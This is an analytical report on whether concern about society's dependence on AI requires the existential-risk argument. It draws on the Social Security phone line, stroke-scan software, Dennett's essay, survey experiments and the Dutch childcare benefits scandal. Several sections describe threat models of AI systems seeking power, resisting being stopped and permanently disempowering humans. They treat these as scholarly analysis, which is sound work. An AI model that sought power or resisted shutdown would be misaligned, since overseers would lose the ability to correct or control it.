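# Does concern about society's dependence on AI need the existential-risk argument?

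## The question and the two arguments it compares

Many people worry that hospitals, courts, benefit offices, schools and firms are coming to rely on AI systems that they can neither check nor do without. This worry often appears alongside a more dramatic one, that AI systems will someday permanently take power from humans. Writers on technology disagree about how closely the two worries are connected, and particularly about whether someone who thinks a takeover is far-fetched still has reason to fear dependence.

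The telephone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American pensions and disability benefits, is an ordinary example of the reliance in question. Since August 2024 the line has run on a cloud platform with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions and automated menus for requests such as a replacement Medicare card. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025. The true increase may be smaller, because the auditors did not check the 2024 figures, and until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, so a single caller could be counted more than once. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that automation handled 1.6 million of about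 5.1 million calls in September 2025, a little under a third. The Social Security Administration (2026) has since put the share at nearly 40 percent.

Over the same period, the number of agency employees available for the line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 the following June. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the line, and its reported average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. Employees do no field-office work on the days they are assigned to the line. Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026) reports that over 2,000 employees were reassigned, after a year in which the agency cut 7,000 jobs.

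### Use, dependence and overreliance

A function depends on an AI system when withdrawing the system before an alternative was back in place would make the function stop or fall below an acceptable level. The phone line comes close to this. Without automation, staff would receive well over a million more calls a month, and they already cannot answer everyone. In fiscal year 2025, about 25 million calls ended without the caller getting any service. The agency has a fallback, meaning people, skills, equipment or suppliers that can carry on without the AI system. But part of that fallback is employees it has moved from other work, and the auditors did not test how far service would drop without the automation.

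Using a system is a weaker condition than depending on it. Stroke services in England use software that reads brain scans for signs of a major stroke, and NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the share of patients who had a clot removed rose from 2.3 to 4.6 percent at the hospitals using it, against a rise from 1.6 to 2.6 percent elsewhere. These hospitals treated strokes before they had the software, and one with a specialist on site to read scans would probably be slower without it but keep the service. The study found the largest gains in hospitals without such a specialist, and it is less clear that they could manage without the software. What counts as an "acceptable level" can also change. A rate of 2.3 percent was normal a few years ago, but a hospital that has doubled it may not accept going back. An institution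 can therefore become dependent without anyone losing a skill, because the system has raised the standard.

Overreliance means trusting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A pensioner who accepts a wrong answer from the chatbot, when saying "agent" might have brought a human to the phone, has over-relied on it without depending on it. Dependence also occurs without overreliance. Doctors at a small hospital might know their scan software's exact error rate and trust it no more than that rate warrants, but still depend on it because nobody else is available to read a scan at three in the morning.

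### The takeover argument

The takeover premise is the claim that AI systems will seek and gain power over humans against their wishes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, builds this premise into a six-step argument about the years up to 2070. The labels below are from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), by a critic of the argument.

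1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to grasp what power over people would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
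4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, on a scale that Carlsmith illustrates with more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities can be multiplied. In 2021 he gave 65 percent to the possibility step and 80 percent to the incentives step, or 52 percent for both. His overall figure was about 5 percent, which implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that the other four steps would all hold if the first two did. He raised the overall figure to above 10 percent in May 2022. He also warned against reading much precision into any of these numbers, and pointed out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one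 of his steps failed.

The claims about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner with almost any badly chosen goal has some reason to acquire it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but says the argument requires the much stronger claim that many artificial agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He finds that neither the informal case for the stronger claim nor the mathematical theorems offered in support establish it. Some of his evidence is weak. He asked the chatbot model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined, but a model's answer to a hypothetical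 question is a poor guide to what an agent does when it has tools and a task. Still, people who have studied the takeover premise closely clearly disagree about it, so a concern about hospitals and benefit offices depending on AI would be easier to defend if it didn't require that premise.

### The dependence argument

A plain version of the dependence argument has four steps.

1. An institution delegates a function to an AI system, usually because the system is cheaper, faster or better.
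2. The alternative decays. Staff leave, suppliers close, and those who remain lose the ability through lack of practice, a process known as deskilling.
3. The system fails, makes errors, or is no longer available because someone has withdrawn it.
4. People come to harm that a working alternative would have prevented or reduced.

Both arguments start from the claim that useful systems get deployed, which Carlsmith's argument covers under incentives and the dependence argument under delegation. In both, competition can push a reluctant institution to deploy them. They also loosely share the premise that deployed systems will sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, but the dependence argument needs only an ordinary bug, a wrong answer or an unpaid bill to the supplier. It does not need possibility in Carlsmith's sense, since a scan reader or a phone menu can create dependence without planning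 anything. Nor does it need power-seeking, disempowerment or catastrophe, because harm to some people is enough for its conclusion. The dependence argument's remaining step, decay of the alternative, has no counterpart among Carlsmith's six, because a sufficiently capable system could in principle overpower a society that had kept all its skills.

That missing step affects a point Carlsmith makes in passing. He thinks AI systems that do not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but that humans will find this harm easier to contain, since such systems "won't try to maintain that power if/when humans try to stop them." This is reasonable as a claim about how the systems behave, but it assumes that people will be able to stop them. An office that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand may keep a faulty system running for months, even if the system does not resist being shut down.

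### What "existential" means

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. Carlsmith takes his version of the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An asteroid could cause such a catastrophe without an AI takeover. A takeover attempt might also fail. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that deployed systems will steal money or seize infrastructure and that humans will then contain and correct them. Even a successful takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if the last of his six steps holds, and someone who expected the machines to build a good future might reject that step. "Existential risk" and "takeover" therefore mean different things, and since each can be present or absent, there are four cases.

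| | The loss is permanent and humanity-wide | The loss is limited or recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Machines seek power | AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, as in Carlsmith's full argument | AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, and humans stop them and repair the damage |
| Machines do not seek power | Gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, and never regain it | A benefit office's phone automation breaks down, and too few staff remain to take the calls |

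Rejecting the takeover premise removes only the top row. Most worries about dependence belong in the bottom-right cell. The bottom-left cell complicates any attempt to separate dependence from existential risk, because it contains a catastrophe without a takeover.

The word "existential" has a second meaning that fits none of the four cells. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the Applied Ethics Center of UMass Boston, argued in a 2023 essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, that the danger of AI is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He meant that AI threatens abilities and experiences that people regard as part of being human. People who leave hiring or lending decisions to algorithms make fewer judgements and, he expects, get worse at making them. Recommendation engines leave less room for chance discoveries, and if chatbots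 put an end to writing assignments, teachers lose a way of teaching students to think. Eisikovits says that humanity will survive these changes, so he is not describing an existential catastrophe as defined above.

His essay also dismisses takeover scenarios as science fiction because AI applications carry out specific tasks and cannot plan toward goals of their own. That claim was about the systems of 2023 and holds up poorly today. His argument about human judgement does not depend on it, and would stand even if AI were far more capable than he supposed. But the essay asserts that people lose a capacity they stop exercising without offering data on how much or how fast.

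### Three ways for the worries to stand apart

Someone who says that concern about dependence on AI is separate from existential risk may mean that dependence can do harm even if no existential catastrophe occurs, that it doesn't make one more likely, or that the two problems need different solutions. One of these claims can be right while another is wrong. For example, a frayed electrical cable can give someone a shock even if it never starts a fire, but it also makes a fire more likely, and the same repair prevents both.

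Logical independence means that the dependence worry still follows if the takeover premise is false. The four-step argument meets this condition because none of its steps involves machines that want power. This shows only that some harm remains without the premise. How much harm remains depends on the facts of each institution.

Causal independence means that dependence neither raises nor lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe. This is a claim about the world, and it is much harder to defend. Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure among the things that would help a power-seeking system, because factories, laboratories and power grids that run without human labour would be easier for it to control. If he is right, a society that lets its human operators go to save money also removes an obstacle to takeover. Dependence could also lower the risk. Carlsmith expects harmful failures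 to lead to product recalls, new laws and stricter standards, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. He is discussing power-seeking systems, but the collapse of an ordinary public service might prompt some of the same rules earlier.

The two worries are independent in practice if they call for different remedies or compete for attention and money. More staff on a phone line would protect pensioners regardless of a future AI system's goals, while research into those goals does not help the people on hold. Other measures could address both worries. For example, an operator that rehearses switching a system off learns about both its fallback and its control over the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett stressed the competition for attention, arguing that warnings of an AI takeover distract from the problem of reliance. This report applies all three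 tests to each of the seven cases that follow, wherever the facts allow.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents into seven domains with 24 subdomains. It places "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "Loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction, and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" under system failures and limitations. This classification doesn't settle whether concern about dependence needs the existential-risk argument. The overreliance entry combines emotional and material dependence, which can occur separately. A breakdown of the system itself would more naturally go under "Lack of capability or robustness", two domains away from overreliance, even when the damage comes from having no fallback.

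Separate headings help an auditor work through a checklist, but they don't show whether one risk contributes to another. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap and that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. Their second scheme, which they call causal, records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Neither scheme shows whether delegating key decisions, which they file under loss of agency, makes it easier for a misaligned system to gain power.

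## Dennett's argument that warnings of takeover distract from reliance

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, a short 2015 essay in the online magazine Edge, Daniel Dennett argued that we should worry about reliance on AI rather than a takeover by it. The Singularity is the hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over the world. Dennett compared the idea to an urban legend because it combines some scientific plausibility with a thrilling punch line.

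Dennett claims in his essay that people are handing control over their lives to machines that do not understand what they are doing, and that alarm about the Singularity distracts people from this. The handover could be dangerous even if the alarm distracts nobody, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### The argument step by step

Dennett's reasoning about the handover comes down to six premises.

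1. Each act of delegation makes sense on its own. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a GPS system keeps better track of a car's position than its driver does, although neither device can think.
2. Once a machine is more reliable than human experts, the experts have a duty to defer to it. Dennett's example is Watson, IBM's question-answering system. If Watson turned out to diagnose illness better than doctors, they would be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit.
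3. No field is clearly exempt. Dennett imagines that law and even science done by hand could become niche crafts, like artisanal pottery.
4. Handing over mental work is harmless as long as people do not overrate the machines and do not lose their own skills.
5. People tend to overrate machines. They have credited programs with understanding at least since Eliza, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. As a result they ask too much of machines and trust results that they shouldn't.
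6. People lose skills that they stop using, and the more they depend on machines, the more helpless they become if the machines shut down.

Dennett concludes that the real danger is giving machines authority far beyond their competence. None of his six premises involves a machine that wants power. He says that whether Watson thinks is beside the point, and that the disaster he fears does not require faster chips or theoretical breakthroughs. His argument therefore passes the test of logical independence, because someone who is certain that machines will never try to take over can accept every step.

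Dennett's argument resembles the four-step dependence argument above but adds the duty to defer. With this duty, ethics and the law can push an institution to delegate, as cost and competition do. A hospital that cares only about its patients may then be no freer to refuse a good diagnostic system than one that wants to cut costs. If Dennett is right, telling professionals to be more careful will not prevent dependence, because careful professionals will be among the first to defer.

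The duty is less absolute than Dennett makes it sound. A system that outperforms every doctor on average can still be wrong about a particular patient, and a doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the system's data. The doctor should sometimes overrule the system, but needs enough skill to know when.

The fourth premise also does not establish the conclusion. Even if delegation is harmless when people keep their skills and judge machines correctly, it is not necessarily harmful when they fail to. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map may never need one. Harm occurs only if someone acts on a bad result, or if the machine stops working when nobody can take over. The last two premises describe these routes to harm, but how often either occurs varies between institutions.

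Dennett supports his claim that people lose skills with the maxim "use it or lose it" and offers no measurements, though researchers have since measured such a loss among Polish endoscopists. He also gives no evidence that an internet crash would cause a panic in which "we could destroy society in a few days," a claim much stronger than his argument needs. If he were right about the crash, dependence could cause something close to an existential catastrophe without any takeover.

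### Which half survives competent machines

In the essay's last sentence, Dennett describes the machines as "basically clueless in almost all regards". That description was fair in 2015 but is much less so in 2026.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, rates a model by the longest task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as much as METR's tasks can reliably measure. The figures show that some models can now carry out long pieces of skilled work, though not that a model could run a benefit office, since the tasks are mostly software tasks.

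If AI becomes more accurate and people's trust in it stays the same, overreliance shrinks, which weakens Dennett's point about overrating. But trust may rise too. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) wrote that generative AI is "nearly accurate", so people gradually stop being suspicious of it and then miss its occasional large errors. People also give better systems harder tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A reader who knew the field less well might have accepted them.

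Dennett gives a version of the warning that has aged better in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. He says that people will overestimate how much their thinking tools comprehend and will give them authority too early. He also argues that competence does not require comprehension. A system can therefore do well on familiar cases and fail on a strange one, and someone who assumes that it understands the task will not expect the failure. This worry applies even if the machine has some understanding, and it would fade only if systems became reliable on unfamiliar cases too.

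Loss of skill, by contrast, gets worse as machines become more competent. People give a better machine more work and have a stronger duty to defer to it, so they get less practice. In his Watson example, Dennett supposes a machine that outperforms every doctor. Doctors who deferred to it would not be overrating it, but after twenty years they might be unable to diagnose without it. Dennett's closing sentence about clueless machines does not cover this case, even though the case follows from his own premises.

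Whether people are left helpless when an AI system shuts down does not depend on its accuracy either. An AI that reads scans perfectly is as useless as a bad one when the network is down or the hospital has not paid the supplier. The amount of harm depends on whether the hospital has kept a fallback.

Dennett presents overrating AI and loss of skill as separate conditions, but loss of skill can also bring overrating back and make it harder to notice. The researchers who rejected the agents' results could do so because they had done the research themselves. If researchers stopped doing such work, fewer people could tell a sound result from a plausible one, and the rest would have to trust the system based on its past record.

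In an essay from January 2026, the futurist Roger Spitz restates the argument without assuming that machines are clueless. He says that AI will change people's relationship with machines once it handles complex systems better than people do, even without human-level general intelligence. He argues that people who let algorithms recommend their decisions will lose the ability to decide, and that "reliance may slip easily into dependence."

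Unlike Dennett, Spitz calls the result an existential risk. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is much like the one given earlier, and says that curtailing human agency is a concrete example. To meet that definition, the loss of agency would have to be permanent and affect humanity as a whole, but Spitz gives no reason to think that people could not relearn how to make decisions. His argument supports worrying about dependence better than it supports calling it an existential risk.

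The rise in competence also weakens Dennett's case against worrying about takeover. He grants that the Singularity is possible in principle, but sets it aside mainly because the machines of his day were tools without understanding, which he calls "auto-pilots". He doesn't argue that a machine able to plan and carry out long tasks would be safe. A reader in 2026 can keep the worry about lost skills, but needs a better reason to think takeover is remote.

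### Do takeover warnings distract people?

Dennett's second claim, that alarm about the Singularity distracts people from "a more pressing problem", concerns practical independence.

Others have made the same complaint about particular audiences. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how to assess risk in public debate, responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The UK House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Newspaper readers, government ministers and research funders could each be distracted independently, and evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others.

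The best evidence concerns the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced their samples for gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

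Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

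If takeover warnings distract people, those who read them should rate the immediate harms lower. The table shows how the existential headlines affected those ratings. The p-values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
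|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only clearly significant one is an increase, so reading about extinction apparently did not make people less worried about bias or lost jobs. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Both increases were significant.

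The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which Dennett would predict but which narrowly misses significance after the correction. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's reported effect and uncorrected p-value of 0.45 are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but one as large as the second study found looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and participants rated all the statements instead of only one of each kind.

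Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. The two kinds of risk formed separate clusters in a statistical analysis of the answers. The public seems to see them as different problems and to find the immediate harms more pressing, as Dennett did.

The experiments test Dennett's claim less directly than they test the general complaint. Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and job losses among the immediate harms that worried people most. Losing a skill or a fallback is a less familiar danger, and people who have barely thought about it might be easier to distract. People can also raise every score at once on a rating scale, but they can't spend the same time and money on two problems. Reading five headlines once is also much weaker exposure than years of news coverage.

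A survey of the public also can't show what happens to research funding, press coverage or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, makes this point about the experiments. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions of existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. These discussions show only that officials spent time on the subject, which they might otherwise have spent on something unrelated to AI.

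To establish distraction at this level, researchers would need to know how the time or money would otherwise have been spent. In the case of the Social Security phone line, they would have to show that concern about takeover occupied someone who would otherwise have insisted on more staff. A donor who pays for research into the goals of future AI systems may never have considered paying for telephone staff. But a parliamentary committee with one session on AI has to choose its witnesses, so the two concerns do compete for its time. The distraction claim is probably true of some institutions and false of others, and nobody has measured how many.

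Takeover warnings may not hold the public's attention at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have failed to mobilise the public in a sustained way, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, advocates who want action on takeover have a practical reason to discuss nearer harms as well.

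Dennett's essay also suggests how takeover warnings could do harm without distracting anyone. He complains that the public imagines any impressive program as an agent much like a human being. Stories about machines that scheme and conquer could strengthen this picture, which might lead people to trust chatbots too much. According to the review on anthropomorphism, treating AI as human may also make speculative minds seem vivid, but its causal role needs further research. Hoes and Gilardi's main results do not settle whether such stories increase trust in chatbots, because someone can believe that AI is capable of great harm without trusting its answers.

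### How 272 experts ranked reliance and misalignment

Dennett claims that reliance is a more pressing problem than takeover, and experts in AI risk have been asked to make comparisons of this kind. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

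The survey used the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad they expected the next five years to be. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance, 127 in loss of human agency and 125 in AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes.

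Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. For AI systems that pursue their own goals, the experts gave an average probability of catastrophe of about 17 percent if nothing changes and 9 percent with pragmatic measures. The most severe risk was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and the ability to spread itself, at 21.5 percent if nothing changes.

The gap is narrower in the future where pragmatic measures are taken. The experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in that future, and only five risks more than 10 percent. Neither overreliance nor loss of agency was among the five, so both fall between 5 and 10 percent. The figure for systems with their own goals is therefore at most about four percentage points higher than the one for overreliance, and may be no higher than the one for loss of agency.

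In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them over the same five years, and overreliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation fits dependence well, because deaths and financial losses are harder to imagine from a slow loss of competence than from a cyberattack. The researchers also warn that their thresholds may favour sudden harms over gradual ones. One expert described overreliance as a gradual erosion of judgement that is very difficult to reverse once institutions have built it in, and a five-year horizon would miss much of that erosion.

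The survey does not measure the probability of a takeover. Its category for systems with their own goals includes behaviour that falls well short of seizing power. Its category for dangerous capabilities includes harm by malicious people as well as by misaligned systems. A loss of $100 billion is also much less severe than permanent disempowerment. The participants were not chosen for their record as forecasters, and the authors note that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In an earlier tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

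These experts give Dennett little support on severity, but more support for his view that the danger is close. One expert writing about overreliance found it hard to imagine that the harm would be negligible, because lawyers had already submitted court briefs with material invented by AI systems. Dennett could accept that overreliance causes smaller harms than a misaligned system might, and still say that it deserves attention sooner because it is already happening. Whether that is a good reason depends on how close the larger danger is.

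### The case for attention to takeover

People who consider takeover the graver danger can answer Dennett that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. The title of *Big bang, low bar* sums up this argument. If a takeover killed all eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would mean eight million expected deaths. A broken phone line or scan reader could not do damage on that scale. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is above 10 percent, more than a hundred times the probability used here.

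They can also dispute the timing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical review, describes two 2025 works that make the existential-risk case in its strongest form: *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both hold that AI systems will improve themselves until they far surpass humans, and that such systems will have lethally wrong goals. On El Louadi's reading, they treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity as almost certain within a decade. Anyone who believed this would think Dennett's advice perverse, because a surgeon's unaided skills take many years to decline, and preserving them would be useless if humanity died out first.

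The strength of this reply depends on how probable a takeover is. Critics such as Thorstad doubt that the arguments that AI might take over establish much, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will not be persuaded by multiplying it by eight billion people. The calculation also leaves out how much good the attention would do. If another hour of parliamentary time would barely change the chance of a takeover but could save a hospital's backup system, the hour might be better spent on the hospital, even if takeover is the worse danger. The Delphi study does not settle this, because it did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

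Some defenders of attention to takeover deny that it draws attention away from other concerns about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's results and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Gilardi himself drew a milder conclusion, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The results support him about the public, but they do not justify assuming the same about committees and budgets.

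A stronger reason to reject the idea that the two concerns compete is that one problem may worsen the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI systems can also make existential risks worse. An existential risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe without being one itself. The paper proposes ways this could happen and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. If dependence on AI is such a factor, Dennett is right that it deserves attention, but he is wrong to treat warnings of takeover as a distraction from it.

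One expert in the Delphi study chose both loss of human agency and misaligned goals as top concerns. The expert feared that society would come to depend so heavily on vast numbers of interacting AI agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI had a much smaller version of this problem when it withdrew the chatbot model GPT-4o and users objected. For someone with this fear, a working fallback also makes it possible to switch off a system that has started to seek power.

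## Dutch childcare benefits: officials who deferred to a risk score

In 2015, Dennett warned that people would overrate machines and give them too much authority. By then, the Dutch tax authority had been using a risk model for two years to flag childcare benefit claims that looked wrong. Its treatment of the parents it suspected became a national scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

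The Netherlands reimburses working and studying parents for part of their childcare costs, from a third for families with high incomes to 96 percent for some with low incomes. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The tax authority pays it before it can check the claim and later recovers any overpayment. This leaves the system open to fraud. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pushing the tax authority to fight fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case added to the pressure.

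### How the model scored applications

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the most detailed account of the model in July 2020, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The process had four steps.

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare centre.
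2. The model checked each month's applications against the scorecard and gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. An application needed points on several indicators to score high.
3. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to employees for a manual check. The tax authority said that in principle it checked everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that.
4. The employee could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents. If the documents were in order, the tax authority paid the benefit along with any arrears.

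The employees could not see which indicators had produced a score. They knew that an application was rated among the riskiest of the month, but not whether the reason was a long drive to the childcare centre or that the parent was a foreigner.

Dutch citizenship was one of the model's indicators. The director of the benefits department told investigators that lacking it raised an applicant's score but could not produce a high score alone. Records confirm that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority says this use began in 2013. The regulator ruled the use unlawful because a less intrusive method would have worked. It also ruled the use discriminatory because the tax authority had no objective justification for it. The model had stopped using the indicator by then, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

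Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked "independently and autonomously". According to the regulator, however, staff added new examples and retrained the model from time to time, and investigators obtained eight of the resulting scorecards. The model was much more like a credit score than an agent that makes plans.

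### What happened to the families

According to Amnesty International, a family's payments stopped immediately when the model selected their application, whereas the regulator says only that selection could delay payments. The employee who reviewed the application could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the mistake. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The demands easily came to tens of thousands of euros.

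If a parent with this label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking for either. That second label barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the tax authority harmed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. These totals are five years old and will have changed. Poor cooperation between agencies, changing political demands and a complicated procedure slowed the payments, and some parents faced years of waiting. Amnesty objected that the fixed sum offered no redress for the discrimination.

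A parliamentary committee said in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, the committee found institutional bias and concluded that officials had hidden information or misled parliament. The cabinet then admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. The state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's findings (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021), and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in November 2021.

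### Weizenbaum and Danaher on rule by program

Decades before the scandal, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described institutions that act on programs nobody in them understands. Weizenbaum, who created Eliza, contrasted these programs with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Apart from bugs, anyone who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer was disagreeing with a mathematical theory, which they could look up. The large programs that governments and armies relied on had no theory behind them. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the programs came into use.

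Weizenbaum thought that officials who relied on such a program would apply "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly" while believing that they were still making the decisions. Nobody would then be responsible for the result, and nobody would have grounds to challenge it. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it and disagree. (He also thought that institutions would become unable to give such programs up, which is a separate claim.)

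The Dutch model fits this description only in part. Humans could understand it, since the regulator's investigators were able to read the scorecards, but the tax authority didn't show reviewers the reasons for a score. A reviewer who had seen the scorecard would still have had little to argue with, because it was a list of points with no explanation of why a foreigner should be more likely to fill in a form wrongly.

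The tax authority also gave the regulator a poor account of its own model. In July 2017 it said that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that this had not been the whole truth. Weizenbaum was right about the officials who wrote the first answer if they didn't know what the model used. If they did know, they concealed it, which they could have done with a simple program too.

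In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher offers a different diagnosis. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He says explicitly that he does not mean computers seizing control of government. His subject is legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to force its decisions on people. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both good outcomes and a fair procedure, for example one that the people affected can understand and contribute to.

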